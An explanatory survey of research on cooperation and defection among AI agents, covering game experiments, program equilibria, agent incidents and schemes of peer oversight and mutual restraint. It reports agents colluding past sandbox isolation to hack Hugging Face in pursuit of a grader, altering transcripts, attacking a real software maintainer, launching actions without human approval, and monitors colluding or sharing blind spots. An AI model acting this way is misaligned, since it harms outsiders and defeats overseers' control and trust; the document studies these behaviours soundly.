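| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediator | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

The trust game figures need care, because the pair's total depends only on whether the investor invests. They don't show whether the partner shared.

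Contracts worked best overall, especially in the public goods game, where repetition achieved only a third of the gain. With three players, an agent that retaliates against one free-rider also hurts the third player, while a contract can penalize only the free-rider. Mediators did slightly worse than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even after the group had chosen a good mediator.

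Reputation did worst. One difficulty is that an agent that punishes a cheat leaves a defection on its own record, which its next partner may mistake for cheating. Agents earned less with the fuller record, although it shows whom an agent defected against and so should solve this problem. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly. The models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

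For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept moving to the models that earned more. All six models began with equal shares of a population, and the more successful ones grew over 1,000 steps. Without support, selection removed most of the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o lost ground because it cooperated with partners that defected, and it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection had the opposite effect and favoured models that used the mechanism well. (This calculation needs a payoff for each combination of models, which the reputation games don't provide.)

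The calculation assumes better conditions than real markets offer. Users can choose only among these six models, so nobody can enter with an agent trained to find loopholes. The mediator is honest, and the system enforces every contract perfectly and at no cost. Each combination also had only three runs. Contracts can also hurt the agents that accept them. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though this estimate is very uncertain.

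Models from four developers defected under the original rules but mostly cooperated once the rules changed. This points to a structural cause. The models' stated reasons fit that explanation, since the models mostly justified cooperation by their own payoff. But Tewolde and colleagues gave every model the same selfish instruction and didn't test a cooperative one. The experiment therefore shows how incentives affect agents that pursue their own interests, as an agent working for one firm often will.

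### Apologies and compensation

Contracts settle the consequences of a defection in advance. Without one, an agent that has defected can still apologise. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied when language models apologise and what happens next. The researchers paired each of four models with a copy of itself and told both agents how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. The agents then decided whether to apologise, saw each other's messages, and made one more move.

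GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected, including when their partner had defected too, and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 was less predictable and sometimes apologised after both agents had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised even when it had cooperated and its partner had defected. In all 30 such cases with no earlier history, both agents then defected.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent defected against a cooperative partner and then apologised.

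| Model | Words only: apologiser then cooperated | Words only: partner then cooperated | Apology with payment: both cooperated | Payment possible but not made: both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 | one case only |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 | no cases |

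Claude's apologies carried some information, because after defecting without apologising it cooperated only 41 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually kept their word, but their partners often didn't trust them. Each partner was a copy of the apologiser, so Gemini evidently did not treat its copy's apologies as reliable, although they nearly always were.

Payment isn't a reliable sign of cooperation across models. For Gemini, it predicted cooperation better than words did, by a margin too large to be chance. For Claude, words predicted cooperation better, but there were so few cases that this could be luck. GPT-5.5 almost always paid and Mistral always did, so neither had enough cases of nonpayment for a comparison.

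In theory, attaching a payment to an apology should help, because an honest agent and a cheat can send the same apology when no payment is required. If a scheduler gains 2 points by overbooking and gives up 3 when it apologizes, it ends up a point worse off, so the apology is useless as a cover for cheating. A voluntary payment has the same effect as the contract, except that a cheat can decline to make it.

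Some of the failures look more like confusion than bad faith. In the game, "Option A" meant defection, but Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both agents choose it as a way to cooperate. In the second experiment, Mistral recommended this in all 30 of the explanations it gave after being cheated. An agent that has mixed up the two moves can apologise, promise to cooperate and then defect without meaning to deceive anyone.

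The agents also chose whether to apologise and pay, so the results don't show what effect a payment has. Ufeoshi and colleagues suggest setting payment amounts at random in future work. The researchers also made up the previous round, so the agents were apologising for moves they had never made.

### A forced betrayal

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, caused a breach themselves midway through a game. Two agents running on Gemini Pro each chose a number of units every round. Each unit earned its owner 15 points minus the two agents' combined total. Two selfish players would settle on 5 units each and earn 25 points each. If both hold back to 3.75 units, each earns about 28 points. The agents reached 3.75 by the fifth round through small concessions.

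In the sixth round, the researchers forced one agent to raise its quantity to 5.625 units, the most profitable breach against a partner at 3.75. The other agent retaliated by raising its own quantity to 5. The researchers then cut the offender's quantity to 2.5, and its partner returned to 3.75. This cut, which Yao and colleagues call an apology, involved no words and was closer to compensation, because an agent that chooses 2.5 against a partner at 3.75 earns about 22 points instead of 28, while its partner earns about 33.

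For the agent that Yao and colleagues overrode, the breach resembled an accident because it didn't come from the agent's own strategy. Its partner could not know that and responded much as contrite tit for tat prescribes, retaliating and then stopping once the offender had made amends. But the agents may not have come up with this response themselves. The cooperation prompt printed for another game in the same paper instructs agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits them. Yao and colleagues also don't say how many times they ran the test.

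Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. In larger groups where agents saw only the combined quantity, they behaved erratically and never settled into cooperation. An agent in such a group can't tell which agent broke the arrangement or recognise when one is holding back to make amends.

### Agents that can read each other's code

In the tests described so far, each agent had to judge its partner by past moves, messages or payments. A computer program can also read its partner's code before acting.

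Suppose each firm submits a booking program instead of choosing a number of hours. The cluster gives each program the other's source code and then runs both. A simple program could keep to the quota if the other program is identical to it and overbook otherwise. If both firms submit this program, they cooperate even in a single round, and each earns 3 points. If one firm submits anything else, the other firm's program overbooks, so the firm that switched earns at most 1 point. Neither firm can gain by changing only its own program, so game theorists call this a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to 1984.

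The rule fails if the two programs' code differs at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to the code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the two versions are no longer identical, so both defect. Two firms that wrote the same rule independently would have this problem from the first day, and two that started with the same file would have it once one of them changed its copy.

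A better program checks what the other program will do instead of what its code looks like. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proof for this. Its programs can cooperate without having identical code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects against them. A later version, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since a sound proof system can't prove anything false, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect.

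DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if both have enough room to search for proofs, though this is less obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove "a proof of this statement would make it true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can establish this from the code, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and both programs find that proof.

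Another repair lets a program simulate its opponent before choosing, but if both programs always do this, neither ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every level above it copies that choice. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain averages 20 levels. The method gets harder with three players, because each simulation can start two more.

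*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines which of eight programs, including DupocBot and one that always defects, survive when the more successful ones spread. When programs could identify each other exactly, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. When programs had only partial information about each other, cooperation depended on a sharp threshold. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means exact identification, programs that required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating all defected at 0.47 and all cooperated at 0.48. The exact figures depend on which eight programs are used.

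Language models cannot be read this way. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet prove from them that the model will keep to a quota. Comparing weights could show that two agents run on the same model, but the same model can behave differently under different prompts. Companies also often keep their weights secret.

Testing an agent's behaviour cannot fully replace reading its code. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each agent can change what it does without changing what its partner observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, that means mutual defection. An agent that can recognise a test has this freedom, because it can keep to the quota in every test and overbook afterwards.

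A language model can write a short program that decides for it whether to cooperate. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs. In a test on 239 programs, the best model was about 88 per cent accurate at predicting whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. The programs that a model wrote for repeated games examined the opponent's code most in the first round, then relied increasingly on past play. Selection did not reliably favour cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either agents instructed to cooperate or agents instructed to deceive could take over the population.

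Such a commitment also needs a host that runs the submitted program and prevents the agent from overriding it, so the parties must trust the host, as they would a mediator. Readable commitments could also help an agent and the agent assigned to monitor it protect each other, which is why Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their model as collusion.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Forgiveness, apology and compensation suit accidental defections because they restore an arrangement that both sides still want, without changing the incentives or the agents. The experiments support this only indirectly, since neither apology study let an agent make a genuine mistake.

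Design flaws call for retraining, as with Claude in the vending simulation, or clearer instructions, as with GPT-5-mini in the simulated company. Forgiving an agent does not fix a flawed reward. Similarly, no apology or payment would correct Mistral's confusion about which move Option A was.

When incentives cause agents to defect, someone has to change the rewards for defecting or remove the conflict, as a coordinator could have done for the coding agents on the shared server. Contracts and mediators have the best experimental support, and repeated play works well between two players who can see each other's moves. Reputation should work in theory, but current evidence gives little reason to rely on it alone.

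A contract can cover some accidents as well. If a scheduler misreads a date and overbooks, it pays the victim the agreed amount, and neither has a reason to retaliate. This depends on an accurate record of the bookings, since a firm that misreads the log could demand payment for a breach that never happened.

Treating a structural problem as an accident can make it worse. Suppose the second firm forgives one overbooking in three, the most that is safe under the usual payoffs. Then customers start rewarding faster service, which earns a firm an extra half point for each day it overbooks. The safe limit falls to one in six, but the second firm doesn't notice and keeps accepting the first firm's apologies.

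The first firm can now profit by overbooking every other day. It earns 5.5 points on those days. On the other days, it keeps to its quota and earns 3 points if the second firm has forgiven it and nothing if it hasn't, which averages out to 1 point. Overall, it averages 3.25 points a day, more than the 3 it would earn by always keeping to the quota. The second firm's average falls from 3 to about 2.3.

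Under plain tit for tat, the same cheating would average only 2.75 points, so forgiveness is what makes it profitable. The first firm's apologies may be sincere, and a new scheduler from another developer would soon discover the same opportunity. A contract penalty of more than 2.5 points for each overbooking would remove that opportunity.

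## Incidents with agents outside simulations

Researchers set up nearly every dilemma described so far, so the results don't show whether agents break arrangements when nobody is testing their cooperation. Reports of real incidents can settle that, and a good report also establishes the order of events. Such reports can't show what would have happened under other conditions, and they rarely show how often incidents occur, because few organisations count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

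Even the basic facts of reported incidents need checking. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They corrected 76 of the records, usually changing a number, a date or a model's name, and two records conflicted with their own sources. One headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, the researchers classified only eight as multi-agent, so evidence about cooperation outside simulations comes from very few cases.

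### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model by running tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents left messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They reached parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

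OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records on its premises for six days. Two were staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

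The agents had little interest in Hugging Face itself. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as instructed, and they wanted a passing score anyway. Within hours they had worked out the right answers, but they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. They hoped to find clues about this grader in Hugging Face's systems. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

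The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. Agents had also altered about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what looked like small tests.

### One group's cooperation, another's defection

The agents cooperated extremely well with each other. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they tried to free-ride. Some tried experiments that were likely to end their own runs so that the others could learn from the results. One agent promised to do this and then hesitated. It received the message "please honor commit" and apparently went ahead.

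Some of the agents that generously risked their runs had little to lose, because they thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One called the sacrifice rational because its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment called off its own attempt when it judged the risk to its task too high.

By colluding in this way, the agents broke a restraint that bound every agent in the test, and so defected from the wider arrangement. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in one assigned program, and the set-up was meant to keep them apart. They got around both limits by working together. As a result, OpenAI's test no longer measured what it was meant to, and Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, had to deal with a break-in.

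Whether an act counts as cooperation therefore depends on which group judges it. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, which was cooperative towards everyone except the other agents. The group's own rules occasionally protected outsiders. When an agent asked on the message board for permission to email a researcher whose data it wanted, another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

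### Why they carried on

One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI lists messages from peers among the causes of the incident. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them showed that a way in worked.

The agents may have joined because others had, but this is only an inference. The share would have risen just as fast if each agent had decided independently that the attack was now worth its time. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 sought access to the grader or information about it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. The investigators didn't have time to check this analysis closely. A researcher could separate the two explanations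 by telling agents about the way in while hiding whether anyone had used it.

The pressure of impossible tasks is better documented. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

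Training is also a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work through a collaboration tool, and it believes they went on to collaborate where they had no such tool. In its records, agents improvised communication channels during training, and the more serious cases, such as passing on data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply over one training run. But OpenAI only infers the link to the collaboration tool, since it reports no comparison with a model trained without it. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing systems outside their task, which might explain just as much of the behavior. Anderson worries that training models to collaborate teaches them deference. This fits the agent that wrote "We should obey collective", but one agent's reasoning can't show where the habit came from.

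OpenAI had also removed safeguards that its customers' versions have, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It later tested what difference this made. In preliminary experiments, the system prompt and software from its coding product could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This is the closest OpenAI's account comes to the second step of the test in the first section, and it suggests that design was the cause. However, the experiments measured break-ins, not secret cooperation.

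Wang and colleagues recreated the agents' first contact in a controlled experiment. They gave each of 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents a task and told half of them that the key they needed had gone to another agent by mistake. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without their key posted requests for it there. None of the 70 agents posted when the same line listed a read-only site instead, although the board was still running. In a further run, 39 of 50 agents without their key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers.

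Haiku comes from a different developer than the models in the incident, so this first step looks partly structural. An agent that can't finish alone may well ask for help if it sees a way to do so. The experiment is weaker evidence about what followed. Its agents had a ready-made board, whereas OpenAI's agents had to improvise theirs. No agent that held a key ever opened the board, so no agent received help or joined an attack.

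### Mythos 5 on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a related case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

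One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents that were being assessed separately helped each other in ways that harmed outsiders.

These agents had looser limits than OpenAI's. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and never told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

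Mythos 5's attack on the software project was probably not accidental. It had described the people it targeted as simulated, but correcting this error didn't stop the behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack, adding information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that this would harm a real person. When a section explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

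Changing the model made much more difference. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. That again suggests a design cause. However, Anthropic's newer models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason. Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and might act differently if it believed they were real. All of these tests involved agents working alone, so they explain the attack better than they explain the offer to collaborate.

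### Contagion or common circumstances

Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, takes the OpenAI incident as a sign that misbehaviour can be highly correlated across copies of a model. Ideas may pass from agent to agent, or a shared environment may push many agents to misbehave in the same way without contact between them. Showing that a model has no lasting hidden goal would not rule out either danger.

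He cautions that the agents on the message board may have been unusually easy to persuade, because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. He adds that much about the models' training was still unknown when he wrote, and he cites one study that found this kind of spread easy to prevent for now. He expects groups like this one to drift towards more ambitious goals, but concedes that this one never pursued a goal beyond passing its tests.

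A month later, *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compared the agents to people in a disaster. Simon's field, crisis informatics, studies how people use communication technology in emergencies. When their usual channels fail, people gather on whatever channel is left and improvise roles and rules there. The paper also covers an earlier incident. In May 2026, OpenAI agents doing timed web research began taking over a dormant German programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions.

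Simon distinguishes how well a group coordinates from whether its beliefs are true and whether it stays within its authority. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got better at coordinating. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. But the signatures couldn't show whether a message was true, and the agents kept confirming to each other a belief about the grader that none of them had tested.

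People in crowds converge without being copies of each other, so if Simon's comparison holds, agents built on many different models would also gather on a spare channel. If the trouble comes mainly from the agents' similarity, a mixed group should contain more agents that refuse. The Hugging Face incident can't show which reading is right, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the same model. Simon also accepts that similar instructions or shared training could explain why the agents separately came up with similar inventions.

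### Everyday failures

Most trouble between agents is far less dramatic. In the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in April 2025, anyone can watch models from several companies pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Each model has its own computer, and they all share a chat. While planning a live event, the agents spent some time looking for a contact list that didn't exist. They had accepted a false claim without checking it, as the agents at OpenAI did with the grader, but they hadn't broken any arrangement.

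The group that attacked Hugging Face also had everyday failures. Its agents could ask others to hold off using a shared resource, or announce a plan and wait for a veto. One agent that needed to restore an unresponsive colleague's file announced a countdown, waited, and then uploaded its own copy. The owner thanked it after coming back. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan, and a third mistakenly posted under someone else's name, which set off a response nobody wanted.

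One agent asked everyone to leave a shared repository alone, then found that somebody had changed it. It couldn't tell whether the change was careless or hostile, the same problem the second delivery firm has with its 70 hours. It decided to reverse the change immediately and post a veto.

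## What the causes of defection mean for schemes of mutual restraint

Members of a scheme of mutual restraint usually agree on how to respond to a breach before anyone can know what will cause it. Three kinds are common in proposals for keeping advanced AI safe: AI systems that watch and report each other, a balance of power among many AI systems, and agreements between developers or states to hold back. Accidents, design flaws and incentives strain each kind differently.

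### AI systems that watch each other

People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, but other AI systems can, and one report is enough to expose a breach. Suppose three checkers examine every booking on the shared cluster, and each misses 10 per cent of breaches. If their misses are independent, 0.1 per cent of breaches (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

The same multiplication applies when AI systems deliberately stay silent about a plot. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that diverse AI systems would be hard to unite in collusion against people. A plot fails if one member exposes it, and developers can give systems different training, knowledge and tasks, limit their communication, and reward those that report. If ten such systems each have an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting a plot, all ten stay silent about 3 per cent of the time.

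Both calculations assume that the agents act independently. If the three checkers are copies with identical blind spots, together they still miss 10 per cent of breaches. If the ten plotters are copies that always decide alike, the chance that they all stay silent is 70 per cent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that classical results on combining judgements assume independent errors, whereas agents built on language models often share training data and fail together.

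Even a small overlap in what the checkers miss removes most of the benefit of using several. In every case in the table, each checker misses 10 per cent of breaches in total, but some of these are of a kind that no checker recognises.

| Breaches that every checker misses | Missed by three checkers | Missed by four checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
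| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three checkers share a blind spot covering 1 per cent of breaches, together they miss ten times as many breaches as they would if their errors were independent, and adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot hardly helps.

Peer oversight works best against accidents. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva consider a game in which several agents each hold part of the answer and any of them can end the game by guessing, even when unsure. They propose monitoring agents as they act, to catch a bad move before it ruins the group's work. Nobody has to decide whether to forgive a mistake that is caught in time.

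Using several checkers can also increase false alarms. Suppose one booking in a thousand is a breach and each checker independently flags 1 per cent of proper bookings by mistake. If a single alarm stops a booking, the three checkers stop about 30 proper bookings for every breach they catch. If two checkers must agree, they stop about one proper booking for every three breaches, but they miss 2.8 per cent of breaches instead of 0.1 per cent.

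Design flaws are more dangerous here, because the checkers may share the flaw they are supposed to find. Training that leads one agent to take a forbidden shortcut may lead its copy to see nothing wrong with it. None of the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, reported it to a human. A checker can also fail because it sees too little. Anderson recalls an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks, which the group then gave to other Claude agents. A checker assigned to one of those agents might have seen nothing to report.

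Incentives can stop even a checker that works perfectly from reporting what it finds. If the firms under inspection choose and pay for their own checkers, one that reports often will lose customers to one that reports less, just as the scheduler that waited its turn did. Supporters can answer that someone else should choose checkers from several developers and pay them for reports that turn out to be true. This is a good answer, but it requires a person or institution outside the scheme to decide which reports are true.

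### A balance of power among AI systems

Under a balance of power, many AI systems of similar strength deter each other. Any system that tried to seize resources or control would face resistance from all the others, so none would try. Supporters like this approach because it doesn't require making every system trustworthy. States with very different aims have sometimes kept the peace this way, and constitutions divide power among branches of government for a similar reason.

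Accidents put a steady strain on this arrangement. Suppose 100 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance a day of breaching a limit by mistake. The chance that at least one does so on a given day is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. Over 30 days it is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 per cent. If the policy is for everyone to retaliate against any breach, they will therefore almost certainly do so within a couple of months, even if no agent means to cheat. For the chance of at least one accident in a year to fall to 5 per cent, each agent could err on no more than about one day in 700,000.

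A milder rule of retaliation, which supporters may propose, would still punish accidents and would let some cheating go unpunished. Suppose the others respond only when the same agent breaches the limit on two consecutive days. Independent accidents would then trigger a response in just 3.6 per cent of years. But errors tend to persist until somebody fixes them, and if half of all mistaken breaches recur the next day, the rule triggers about 18 responses a year. An agent that knows the rule can also cheat every second day without triggering a response, as a player can against tit for two tats.

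A shared design makes breaches rarer but larger, as it did for the 30 schedulers earlier. If all 100 agents are copies that err together, none is left to deter the others when that happens. A balance of power among copies of a few models is therefore much weaker than it would be among as many independent agents.

Structural defection weakens the resistance itself. Suppose an agent that resists a grab for power loses 2 points but saves each of the 100 agents, including itself, 1 point. The group gains 98 points, but the resisting agent ends up a point worse off, so each agent has a reason to leave the job to another. This is the public goods game again, with enforcement as the public good. Agents could agree to share the loss through a contract, but something would then have to enforce the contract.

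### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A balance of power among agents is of little use to people who can't correct those agents. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) concludes that agents that each accept human correction may no longer accept it when they deal with each other.

In a model from 2017, a single agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. The agent is corrigible, meaning correctable, if waiting looks at least as good to it as the other two options. Waiting is useful because the person knows whether the action would do good, but people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident in its action may prefer not to ask.

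Suppose the agent's beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and let *β* measure how erratic the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent is corrigible exactly when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

So the agent's uncertainty favours waiting, and an unreliable overseer makes the agent less willing to wait.

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under the same manager. Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, with a variance of 1 each. The manager has a *β* of 1, and so approves a campaign worth 1 unit only 73 per cent of the time. If only one agent is active, it would wait for approval, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5.

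When both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first campaign plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's estimate written first. (It omits the option of scrapping a campaign, which neither agent ever prefers.)

| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
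| **First agent waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whether the second launches or waits. The second would wait if the first did, but it launches because the first does. Both campaigns go ahead without the manager's approval. By their own estimates, both agents end up far worse off than if both had waited.

This happens because, once the second agent is going to launch anyway, the manager decides only whether the first campaign takes 40 per cent of the budget away from the second. To the first agent, that shift is worth 0.38 on average, with a variance of only 0.32, so the limit on waiting falls to 0.16. The agent is now too confident to ask, because it fears that the manager will mistakenly run only the other campaign.

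A better overseer would help. If the manager's *β* were 0.4, each agent would prefer to wait even while the other launched. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Each agent's choice then doesn't depend on the other's, so a group of corrigible agents stays corrigible at any size. But even a small extra value from acting together can undo this. If the extra is 0.15, an agent that values its own action at 0.4 compares 0.55 with the limit of 0.5 and stops asking.

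The model has two agents that move at the same time, can't communicate, and never revise their beliefs. Nobody has shown that deployed agents reason this way, but the model undermines the assumption that developers can test agents for obedience one at a time and then safely deploy them together. Neither advertising agent misreads anything, and each passes the test alone, so the cause of the defection is closest to structural, although different beliefs would also prevent it.

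An earlier version of the paper applies the idea to two nations whose AI systems respond to cyberattacks. Agrawal and colleagues give each nation 6 points if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. With these payoffs, each system's best choice is to do what the other does, so it should wait if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait.

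Between two systems, a one-third chance that the other waits may be easy to achieve. With 100 systems and the same payoffs, a single system that acts spoils waiting for everyone else. To have a one-third chance that the other 99 all wait, each of them must be about 98.9 per cent likely to wait.

### Agreements to hold back

Rival states face the same choice when they decide whether to race for a powerful technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race to build superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks. It adopts two assumptions from people who want the United States to win that race: that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

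On those assumptions, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished. If the developers lost control of a system that could defeat any army, it could defeat their own country's army. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, undermining the democracy the project was meant to defend. A state would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything from racing.

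If racing is that bad, the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call their situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. The table in their paper has the two unequal payoffs the wrong way round for this definition. Arranged to fit it, the payoffs are:

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
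|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **First state races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back earns 10*p* and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors don't have to be close to perfect, because neither state wants to cheat and each needs only modest confidence in the other.

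The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, and another example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. In that example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China builds it instead. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth, and the case for easy cooperation depends on the answer.

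The number of accidents an agreement can survive depends on how confident each state must be that the other is complying before it will keep to the agreement itself. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 5 per cent of years when a state complies and in 50 per cent when it cheats, and a rival starts out 95 per cent sure that the state complies. By Bayes' rule, alarms in three consecutive years reduce the rival's confidence to 66 per cent, then 16 per cent, then 2 per cent. A rival with a threshold of 11 per cent would keep to the agreement until the third alarm, while one with a threshold of 90 per cent would abandon it and start the race after the first, even if that alarm was false.

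Better monitoring would produce fewer false alarms, but inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state complies may also see enough to plan an attack on it. Katzke and Futerman take this point from research into why arms control is rare. The problem is worst when the military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and both are widespread, so they expect any treaty covering all of AI to fail. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easier to single out because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that this advantage would shrink if developers could spread the training over many sites or use far less computing power.

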